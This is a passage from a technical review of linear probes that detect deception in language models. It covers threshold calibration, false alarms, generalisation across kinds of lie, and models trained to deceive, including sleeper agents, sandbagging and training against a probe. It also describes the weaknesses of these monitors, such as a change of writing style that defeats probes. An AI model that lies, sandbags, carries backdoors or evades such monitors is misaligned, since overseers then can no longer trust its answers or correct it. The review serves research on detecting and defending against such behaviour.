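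### Tasks with many steps

An agent that repairs a program or organises a trip may take dozens of steps, and a monitor may score each one. Assume that the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest steps, that its errors at different steps are independent, and that a single flagged step is enough to flag the task. With a false-positive rate of $p$ per step, the share of honest $n$-step tasks that the probe flags is

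$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For 50 steps this is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because the steps of one task share a subject and a style, and whatever causes a false alarm at one step may well cause another at the next. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold without the assumption. The share of tasks with at least one false alarm lies between $p$ and $np$, or between 1% and 50% in this example. It is 1% if the errors all fall in the same few tasks, and 50% if no task has more than one. So the false-positive rate per step is a very poor predictor of how many tasks a reviewer will have to look at.

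A developer could lower the false-alarm rate per step to 0.02%. That would keep the share of flagged honest tasks at or below 1% however the errors cluster, but it requires a higher threshold, which would miss more lies. Gao's solution is to record only the highest score in each honest task and set the threshold using those scores. Each task then counts once, so it no longer matters how the errors within it are related.

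The price is that the evaluator now needs many honest tasks, since 50 steps from one task are no longer 50 pieces of calibration data. The strictest threshold that $m$ honest tasks can support is the highest score among them. This threshold is too low for a 1% target only if none of the $m$ tasks belongs to the top 1% of honest tasks, which happens with probability $0.99^m$. To keep that risk at 5% or less, the evaluator needs

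$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

A false alarm target of 1% needs 299 independent tasks, a target of 5% needs 59, and the 0.07% target from the example with rare lies needs more than 4,000. These are the minimums for setting a defensible threshold, and they don't guarantee that the probe catches anything at that threshold.

Gao had trouble setting thresholds for probes that predict what an agent will do next. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, the probe had to predict whether a small Qwen model would carry out the instructions. This isn't deception, but the problem of setting a threshold is the same. Gao grouped ten attempts at each case and calibrated on 100 cases. A threshold meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of cases gave them on 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases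 had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%, so the distributions evidently differed. Another version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. For a second benchmark, of office tasks in a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent honest units for calibration and declined to set a threshold.

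A low average can also hide a high rate on one kind of task. At the 5% setting, a text-only monitor in the AgentDojo test raised false alarms on 2.7% of all cases, but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack. There were only two false alarms, both in Slack, so the exact rates are unreliable. Still, a developer whose model mostly works in one app would want to know the rate for that app.

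### What a strict limit does to detection

The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, but it loses most of its detections under a stricter limit on false alarms. Falsification here means an explicit false claim that the record of the run contradicts. The benchmark also includes a combined detector, which raises an alarm when any of three probes does and has an AUROC of 0.943. The other two probes target concealment, where an agent leaves out a material fact it knew, and equivocation, where it uses evasive wording about a problem it had seen.

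| False positives per neutral turn | Falsification runs caught | Runs with any of the three caught | Honest 16-turn runs flagged, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) | 28% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) | 56% |

The last column is an estimate from the formula for many steps, not a result of the benchmark, whose runs average 16 turns. We need the estimate because the benchmark counts detection per run but false positives per turn, which makes the probe look better than it would to someone reviewing whole runs. A probe that catches 56.8% of falsification at a 2% false-positive rate per turn would flag perhaps a quarter of all honest runs, which makes it much less useful than the 2% rate suggests.

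When the false-alarm rate is lowered from 5% to 1%, the probe's detections fall from 37 to 7, so most of the deceptive runs score above about 95% of innocent turns but below the top 1%. The detection rates are rough because there are so few runs. The 95% confidence interval for 7 of 37 is about 9% to 34%.

The scoring rule probably contributes to the false alarms. Apollo's probe averages scores over tokens, while the *AgentDecept* probes take the highest token score in the run. Taking the highest score prevents a short lie from being averaged away, but it also means a single odd token can raise a false alarm in an honest run, and longer runs contain more odd tokens. The combined detector does worse than the falsification probe alone, perhaps because false alarms from all three of its probes count toward a single limit.

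A larger limitation of *AgentDecept* is that its probes respond to how one model represents another model's lies. Gemini models wrote the transcripts, and the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash to get the activations. A developer would have access to the activations of the model that lied. These might give a clearer signal, but *AgentDecept* can't settle that. Its figures are therefore better evidence about thresholds than about how well a probe can detect a model's own deception.

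### The effect of calibration data

Every false-positive rate so far was measured on a particular set of honest text. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a probe's scores on honest chat follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest chat. Scores on honest answers about fraud might have the same spread but a mean of 1, because the subject raises the score, and the same threshold would flag 9% of those answers. If scores on lies about fraud have the same spread and a mean of 3, the probe catches 75% of the lies. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings the false-positive rate on fraud back to 1%, but the probe then catches only 37% of the lies.

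Researchers have described the same effect for other kinds of probe. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), on detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), points out that curated sets of instructions can differ substantially from what real users type, so a threshold that looks well calibrated on curated instructions may behave very differently on real ones. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) measures such a shift for a probe that detects memorised text. The threshold was set so that 10% of positions in general text would exceed it, but 3.8% of positions in number-heavy answers and 12.7% in chat instructions did. These figures count all positions above the threshold, so they are not strictly false-alarm rates, but they show that the shift can go either way.

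Apollo's probe and many of its successors use ordinary chat to set the threshold, though chat is very different from deceptive text. Cooney and colleagues also calibrated on chat. On the models they had trained to deceive, the Apollo probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52, where chance is 0.5 on both measures. The probe could still partly rank deceptive responses above honest ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place to separate them.

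Apollo's probe gave high scores to honest confessions, which suggests that a probe may flag honest text merely because it mentions deception. Fiction and role-play pose a similar problem, because their false sentences need not be lies. An evaluator could add confessions and stories to the calibration data and raise the threshold until the probe flagged few of them. Each probe would then need to be tested to see whether enough lies still scored above the threshold.

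A change in writing style alone can make a probe unreliable. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on plainly written answers from Google's Gemma 3 models, then tested them on the models' answers in eight other styles, such as pirate talk, sarcasm and academic prose. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. At that level, honest answers score about as high as deceptive ones, and no choice of threshold will help much. Kumar reports that adding four of the styles to the training data brought the AUROC on the other four to 0.983, and concludes that the weakness comes from narrow training data. That may be too strong, because the probes in this second experiment read a different layer, where even the probe trained without the extra styles averaged 0.921 on the same four. Most of the recovery therefore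 seems to come from the change of layer.

Kumar also looked at cases in which a model was told to lie but answered correctly anyway, which may make up 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples. The probe separated these from honest answers just as well as it did real lies. These flags are false alarms if the aim is to find false statements, but they might count as successes if the aim is to detect whether a model is acting under an instruction to deceive. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as honest before measuring a false-positive rate.

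Long agent tasks differ from chat in length, format and subject, so a threshold set on chat may give a different false alarm rate on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this mismatch by setting their threshold to flag 1% of innocent steps from the same tasks they tested, which made the rate correct by construction. They acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

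For a check before release, the ideal calibration data would be the same model's honest answers to the test questions, but nobody knows which of those answers are honest, which is why the evaluator is running the probe. Harmless questions on related subjects, such as ordinary microbiology in place of dangerous pathogens, could be used instead. Their vocabulary would be closer to that of the test questions than everyday chat is, but a model might represent the dangerous questions differently even when it answers them honestly.

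### One answer or a whole model

Each false alarm about an answer takes someone time to review. If a review takes ten minutes, the 1,072 flags in the example with 100,000 transcripts take about 179 hours, or nearly two and a half hours for each real case found. That may be acceptable for a serious risk. A developer can also pass flagged answers to a more careful and expensive check. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a training method that works this way. A probe scores the model's responses during training, and those above a threshold go to an expensive labeller who is better at preferring the truth, so a false alarm wastes one of that labeller's labels.

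An evaluator can also wrongly call a whole model deceptive, and the chance of this error doesn't follow directly from the false-positive rate for single answers. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 answers and calls the model deceptive if the probe flags more than 20. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, independently of one another, an honest model will get about ten flags and has less than a 0.2% chance of exceeding 20. Using many answers makes the verdict much more reliable than any single flag. But if the probe's real false-positive rate on these questions is 3%, because the evaluator set the threshold using chat data, an honest model will get about 30 flags and the evaluator will call it deceptive more than 95% of the time.

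Collecting more answers averages out random errors but doesn't correct a misplaced threshold, which pushes every answer in the same direction. More answers then only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong verdict. The difference between a 1% and a 3% false alarm rate would hardly matter to a reviewer who checks flags one at a time, but it decides the verdict on the model. Running several checks also raises the risk of a wrong verdict. If ten independent checks for different kinds of deception each had a 1% chance of wrongly failing an honest model, at least one would do so almost 10% of the time.

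Asking a model whether it is sandbagging can produce a false confession that seems to confirm a probe's false alarm. Cooney and colleagues put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to the standard version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has no known training to underperform. It falsely confessed on three of them, including to having been trained to do badly on certain tests. Gemma 3 27B and two open OpenAI models made no false confessions on the same questions. False positives were also a problem in AISI's blinded sandbagging audit, where auditors had to judge whether each model was sandbagging.

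The harm from a false verdict depends on what the developer does next. At the least, staff have to repeat the tests and search for a flaw that isn't there, which may delay the release. Retraining the model until the flags disappear could do more harm in the long run. Kumar cites experiments by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner in which training a model against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance, but the model still produced deceptive outputs. A developer who retrained an honest model after a false verdict might therefore end up with a probe that no longer works on it. There are no good estimates of these harms. Even for live monitoring, where they should be easier to measure, Gao didn't measure the burden of human review or the effect of wrongly blocked actions.

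## Do probes trained on synthetic data recognise other lies?

Probes trained on one kind of lie often do much worse on another, and sometimes give lies lower deception scores than honest answers. This is a serious problem for checks before release, because evaluators have to train the probe on lies that researchers arranged and then use it to look for any lies the model tells on its own, which nobody has seen. Some researchers blame narrow training data, while others doubt that all deception shares a single pattern of activations.

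### Why the training data are synthetic

Models seldom lie without prompting, so researchers can't simply collect examples. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. An AI judge scored the responses for deception from 0 to 100. Responses to scenarios meant to produce invented facts scored only 6.2, while those meant to produce omissions scored 49.7. Luikham also planned to study distortion but had trouble getting the model to distort facts without an instruction. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, so even these "spontaneous" lies come from synthetic situations.

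Labelling a false answer as a lie also requires knowing what the model believes. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, then asked again under pressure, such as a threat to shut the model down. They treated a contradiction as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about each case. The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changes concerned sycophancy, where a model seems to give up its answer to please the user. Some models had probably changed their answers at random.

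Researchers can avoid most of this work by instructing a model to lie, because the instruction supplies the label. They can also reuse older datasets. About three quarters of FIBS, the large training set that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, consists of existing datasets with follow-up questions added. *SynthDeception* (2026), also from FAR.AI, is a fully synthetic set of realistic agent scenarios in several domains. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of increasing size. A probe that works on both datasets can generalise from one synthetic dataset to another, but it might still miss a lie that no researcher set up.

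### What a probe may learn instead of deception

Deceptive examples in a synthetic dataset usually share features other than deception. They may all follow the same instruction or come from the same sort of character, and a probe can score well by detecting any such feature. Testing on new examples from the same dataset won't reveal this, because the deceptive ones have the feature too. The evaluator needs test cases that contain either deception or the feature, but not both.

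| What the probe may detect | A test that separates it from deception |
|---|---|
| An instruction to lie | The prompt tells the model to lie, but it answers correctly |
| A persona | A character with a motive to lie tells the truth |
| A writing style | Honest and deceptive answers both use a style absent from training |
| A topic | The model writes honestly about fraud |
| The answer the task calls for | The task calls for a false answer |

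An instruction to lie is a poor substitute for a lie if the model often disobeys. Let $d_h$ be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and $d_d$ the share under the deceptive one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that with equal numbers of both instructions, the instruction matches what the model actually did in a share of cases equal to

$$\frac{(1-d_h)+d_d}{2}$$

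When the model was told to lie but answered correctly, Kumar's probe flagged the answer as reliably as it flagged real lies. The probe therefore evidently detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to obey it. If a model never lies when told to be honest, but disobeys the instruction to lie as often as Kumar's may have, the instruction matches its behaviour in only 80% to 86% of cases.

Jayabahu also inserted responses that stated no answer, so they could not be lies about the answer. Probes could still detect which instruction the model had received. EleutherAI, a research group, removed this shortcut from one of its probes by using only cases in which a model had been told to lie. It compared cases where the model lied with cases where it stayed honest, so the instruction could not explain the difference.

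Personas can also cause false positives. Natarajan and colleagues describe a test in which a model played a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but a probe trained on the standard pair of instructions flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest the probe may respond when a character tells the truth even though its role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the answer as honest, possibly because it relied more on whether the answer was correct.

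The collapse Kumar saw when answers changed style was less severe on smaller Gemma 3 models. The average AUROC was 0.652 with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 with 4 billion and 0.609 with 12 billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models more faithfully follow a request to write like a pirate, which overwrites more of the features the probe relied on. If so, an evaluator can't assume that a probe tested on a small model will be as robust on a larger one.

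Kumar also tested whether the probe merely detects how uncertain the model is about its next token. Removing the part of the probe's input that was predictable from this uncertainty lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty explains almost none of the result.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

Jayabahu used a game to study the case in the last row of the table. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the other one.

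| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the secret bit using only conversations with allies. The last two columns are identical in those conversations, so the training data can't determine whether the probe learns the true bit or the expected answer. In conversations with rivals, the columns are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $A$ for the true bit has an AUROC of $1-A$ for the expected answer. A probe that tracks the expected answer will therefore have an AUROC below 0.5 for the true bit and appear to have learned the truth in reverse.

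Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to a rival in every evaluated trial. The model answered in letters whose meaning changed from trial to trial, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a particular letter. Over three training runs, probes trained only on conversations with allies had a mean AUROC of 0.006 when predicting the true bit in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, although someone who saw only the near-zero score could easily have concluded that the model had hidden or lost it.

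The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels, because the mixed probe also trained on about twice as many examples as the ally-only probe. Its 700 examples included rival conversations labelled with the true bit, but an evaluator may not have labelled lies from a new model.

Training on honest conversations does not always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and ally-only probes on these models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. These probes mostly tracked the truth, even though their training labels were ambiguous in the same way.

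Researchers who train a new probe for each prompt or model can make a related mistake, which is to read differences between the probes as differences between the prompts or models. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a system prompt and, for each, trained a probe only on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once and applied to all 14 versions, scored between 0.875 and 1.000, and this is evidence that the prompts had not reversed the model's internal representation of the truth. For the prompt with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Both were perfect on held-out ally conversations, so validation on honest behaviour could not have revealed which probe would fail.

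The game's prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may read a stored copy. Jayabahu therefore built a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, when Jayabahu applied the original game's probe unchanged to inferred bits, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, so separating the truth from the expected answer had not produced a general truth detector.

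Jayabahu also tested whether adding the probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations would make the model honest. At the tested strengths, adding the direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little evidence that the model uses this direction when choosing its answer.

These probes detect what is true rather than classify answers as lies, so the result doesn't directly explain the failures of Apollo's deception probe. But it shows why an AUROC below 0.5 is weak evidence that a model is concealing its knowledge. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same ambiguity caused the low scores in other studies.

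### From one kind of lie to another

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on several kinds of lie across six scenarios. According to Hopkins and colleagues, its main finding is that detectors fail to generalise across types of lie. EleutherAI objects that the benchmark's definition of a lie ignores whether anyone is meant to believe the statement. In one example from the benchmark, the model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says the city is in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts a low probe score on this response as an error, but it may be reasonable to score it differently from a lie that someone is meant to believe.

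Natarajan and colleagues used data from Liars' Bench and Apollo's trial to test whether different kinds of lie need different probes. They wrote 16 pairs of instructions for kinds of deception such as evasion, bluffing and concealment, and trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B with each pair. Seven more pairs covered harmless behaviour such as jokes and role-play. On ten test datasets, the probe trained with the standard Apollo pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

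Specialised probes helped much more on some datasets than on others. The standard probe already scored 0.984 on a set of explicitly prompted lies in a game, so a specialised probe could add almost nothing. On MASK questions in which a model is pressed to contradict a fact it knows, the standard probe scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, which is much better but still too low to rely on.

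The figure of 0.797 is biased upwards because Natarajan and colleagues chose the specialised probes after seeing their results on the same datasets. Picking the best of 16 probes will usually raise the average even if the probes differ only by luck. They therefore split each dataset in half, chose a probe on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen probe was again the best in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences were partly real.

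They also tested whether an evaluator could choose the right probe in advance. They told the model to deceive in each of the 16 ways, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of the 16 cases. It ranked among the top three probes in 8 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. But these tests again used instructions to deceive, so a probe may have succeeded by detecting a familiar request in new words.

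Kumar's comparison between datasets is more discouraging. It includes answers to factual questions from a model told to lie, lies told in role-play, and answers from MASK that contradict the model's apparent belief. The table gives the AUROCs on Gemma 3 27B.

| Training data | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
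| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Each probe was perfect on its own kind of data, but only one of the six transfers was clearly better than chance. Probes trained on role-play had transferred much better on the 4-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.874 on instructed lies and 0.854 on MASK. Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset. This did not improve average transfer on the two largest models, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures.

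Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow, but the results don't show a steady trend. The six transfers average 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar's summary gives 0.711 and 0.602 for the two largest models, which is higher than the detailed results support. The low scores on individual datasets are more informative than the claim about size.

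EleutherAI found similar reversals in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. On a dataset called Iris, the organisers' best baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen, 0.812 on Gemma and 0.475 on Nemotron. On Notus, a harder dataset, it scored between 0.464 and 0.617. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset, but on at least one other it gave significantly higher scores to honest answers than to lies.

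Hopkins and colleagues tested whether training on a model's own lies would help. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, rather than training probes, to answer whether the assistant had lied. They trained these detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed at 0.70–0.75 on new ones, hardly better than asking a model without this training.

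Training detectors on more kinds of lie did not make them better at catching new kinds. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples. Transfer seemed to depend on surface similarity. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw pictures with text characters also caught deliberate mistakes in chess, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. A model may be unable to report why it gave an answer, so training it to answer "did you lie?" can't teach it to do so. Some of the answers labelled as lies may be automatic responses to a cue. Or playing a role may change what the model believes, in which case the label is wrong. Only the first explanation is specific to detectors that ask a model about itself. Bad labels would harm a probe just as much, and a probe trained on them could also learn to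 recognise a setting instead of a lie.

### One direction or many?

If narrow training data explains why a probe misses other lies, then a general signal for deception exists and better training examples would let the probe find it. Alternatively, different kinds of deception may produce different changes in the activations. These explanations are less different than they seem, because a single linear probe can detect several different changes.

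Suppose that one kind of lie changes two activations by $(2, 0)$ compared with an honest answer, and another changes them by $(-1, 2)$. A probe trained only on the first kind might have the weights $(1, 0)$. Its score would rise by 2 for the first kind but fall by 1 for the second, so it would score the second kind lower than an honest answer. A probe trained on both might have the weights $(1, 1)$, which raise the score by 2 and 1. A single probe may therefore be able to catch both kinds of lie even if a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. No single probe could catch every kind only if no set of weights raised the score for all of them, for example because two kinds changed the activations in exactly opposite ways.

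Kumar rejects a single direction partly on the basis of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, but this evidence is weak. A probe using only the first component had an AUROC between 0.609 and 0.804, depending on the model, while a probe using five components had at least 0.908. However, a weighted sum of five components is also a weighted sum of the original activations, so the five-component probe uses a single direction too. The result shows only that the useful direction is not the one along which the activations vary most.

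Kumar also tested for shared structure in the differences between deceptive and honest activations. No component stood out against a baseline made by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. But flipping a whole vector doesn't change how far it extends along any line. If Kumar flipped whole vectors, the baseline would contain nearly the same structure as the data, and even a strong shared direction might not stand out.

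Luikham measured the overlap more directly, by comparing the average change in activations for instructed deception with the change for deception that only an incentive had prompted. The cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Luikham found 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so the two settings share part of their signal but far from all of it.

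Transfer between instructed and uninstructed deception was also uneven. A probe trained on uninstructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception, while the best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.893 on uninstructed deception. That loss was modest, since a probe trained and tested on uninstructed deception scored 0.934. The loss was much larger when the probe also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions. Uninstructed examples are therefore better training data, at least for the one model Luikham studied, but they are harder to collect.

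Luikham also added the directions to the model's activations as it wrote. A direction from instructed deception raised the fabrication score in uninstructed scenarios from 6.2 to 84.8, so the two settings seem to share some mechanism. However, the directions that changed behaviour most came from the last token of the prompt, where the cosine similarity between the two settings' directions was at most about 0.05. The best direction for detecting a lie may differ from the best one for causing it.

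*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides the best evidence that a probe can learn the wrong direction even when its training data contains useful information. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset. On the insider-trading reports, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706. They then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components and searched for a small set that worked better. A probe using about 15 components, with weights still learned only from role-play, reached 0.929.

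That search used labelled examples from the target dataset to choose the components, so 0.929 is an upper limit on what an evaluator could expect without such examples. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target data. A language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference should carry over. A probe using the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, which was 78% of the possible improvement, but achieved only 25% on sandbagging. Using the components that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily worked no better than using all the activations, which suggests that the ordinary probe relied on features peculiar to role-play.

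Even so, the study doesn't show that deception has a common core. The search for each of the three target datasets selected about 7 to 15 components, and only five components were selected for more than one dataset. Random selections of the same sizes would share three or four on average. The useful components may therefore have mostly differed between datasets, although a search among so many components can also select different ones by chance.

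Jayabahu's mixed training and the results of Yoo and Skapars suggest that probes fail on other lies because their training data is too narrow. In both cases, a poor probe missed information that another linear probe could use. Kumar's training with extra styles also supports this explanation, but much of that improvement came from the change of layer. The separate probes of Natarajan and colleagues, the failed transfers in Kumar's table and the reversals that EleutherAI found fit better with the explanation that different kinds of lie produce different signals. None of these results rules out that a single probe could work if it were trained on all the kinds of lie involved.

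The evidence best fits a signal that is partly shared across kinds of lie, with a large part that depends on the kind. If so, more varied training data should help probes detect the kinds it includes, but they could still miss new ones. Hopkins and colleagues found that variety did not improve detection of new kinds, but their detectors had to report on themselves. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes improved with more training data, but more data is not necessarily more varied. A better test would add one kind of lie at a time to a linear probe's training data, keep the number of examples constant, and measure how well the probe detects kinds it has never seen.

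## Do probes work on models that were trained to deceive?

Most of the lies discussed so far came from a prompt that told or pressed a model to deceive. A model that acquired a hidden goal in training would lie without such a prompt, and nothing in the conversation would reveal the lie. Researchers imitate this case by training a model to keep a secret and deny having it. Two studies from 2026 ran probes on many of the same trained models. Cooney and colleagues found that probes lost most of their accuracy, but Hollinsworth and colleagues found that theirs usually scored lies above honest denials. Both results depend on whether the trained models were actually lying.

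### When a false statement is not a lie

Smith and colleagues sort deception into levels, using a scheme from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. Smith and colleagues want detectors for this last kind of deception, because a model that reasons about its overseers could also work around their tests.

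A model trained to deceive may lie out of habit rather than as a strategy. One research team fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. The model probably does this out of habit when it sees the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. An evaluator can test for this by changing the circumstances. If the model tells the same lie when the lie no longer serves any purpose, it is probably not acting strategically.

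Role-play also makes some labels of dishonesty doubtful. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture, then assured the president that all was well. MASK would label this dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

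A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another AI model. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when invited to stop role-playing, but it was very hard to convince that it wasn't Qwen. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid these problems by training a known belief into a model, but they no longer think this works. Fine-tuning shapes a model's behaviour, and researchers still have to infer its beliefs from that behaviour. One technique trains a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact, but the model doesn't always adopt the claim, especially if the claim is implausible.

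Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In one test from Liars' Bench, a user says that the correct answer to a biology question will help him build a weapon, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model can otherwise answer correctly. In an earlier version of this test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then wrote that it had done so on purpose, which is not really an attempt to deceive. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses. That model disagreed with the key on 34% of the responses labelled as lies, so some of those responses may have been correct.

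Suppose that a share $q$ of the responses labelled as lies are sincere or automatic, and that all the labels on honest responses are right. A perfect lie detector then catches only the real lies, and its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{(1-q)+1}{2} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

Wrong labels can make a good lie detector score lower than a poor one. If 30% of the lie labels are wrong, a perfect lie detector scores 0.85, while one that only detects the trained habit scores 1.

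### Proving that the model knows better

To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. If training hides the belief completely, nobody can confirm it exists. Cooney and colleagues warn that test collections may therefore consist of the easier cases, in which at least one method can reveal the belief. They also suspect that making a belief detectable by one method could make it easier to detect by others, but nobody has measured this.

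Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect a model's behaviour beyond what it says about them. For example, a researcher can train a model to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. If the model then translates the user's English sentences into French using feminine forms, its behaviour contradicts its denial.

Asking the model directly is less reliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the base for many earlier model organisms, 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training. In four answers it falsely confessed, including to having a hidden objective. A version trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score responses during training, said that it had a hidden objective but not a secret one. It also agreed that it had a secret objective to take over the world. A model that answers this inconsistently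 may not know its own goal well enough to lie about it.

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. The creators of three families had checked only that the behaviour appeared. For others, a learned link between certain inputs and outputs could explain the results without any such belief. Models in the best-supported family hid a belief about the user's gender, but the one trained to assume a female user assumed a male one in 23% of new situations. A probe may therefore do badly on such models either because it missed their lies or because they weren't lying.

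### Sleeper agents and Claude 3.5 Haiku

An early success with probes raised the same doubts. In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on its sleeper agents. One of these models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. To build the probe, the researchers gave the model two short texts. Each contained a question about whether it was a helpful AI, followed by "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They used the difference between the activations at the last token as the probe's weights. Neither text mentioned code or dates.

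The probe used the model's activations at the last token of each new coding question, before the model had written any of its answer, and predicted whether the model would insert a flaw with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. On the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had not been trained as a sleeper agent, the probe did not distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

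Other controls make the result less impressive. Directions computed from pairs of answers to ordinary factual questions, one of them obviously false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the model's middle layers, the activations varied mainly according to whether a coding question would trigger the bad behaviour, and many directions can detect a difference that large. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations by 10 units, and scores along any direction otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. A direction 80 degrees away from the shift still moves by $10\cos 80^\circ \approx 1.7$ units, enough for an AUROC of about 0.89. The success of one direction is therefore weak evidence that it represents danger or deceit.

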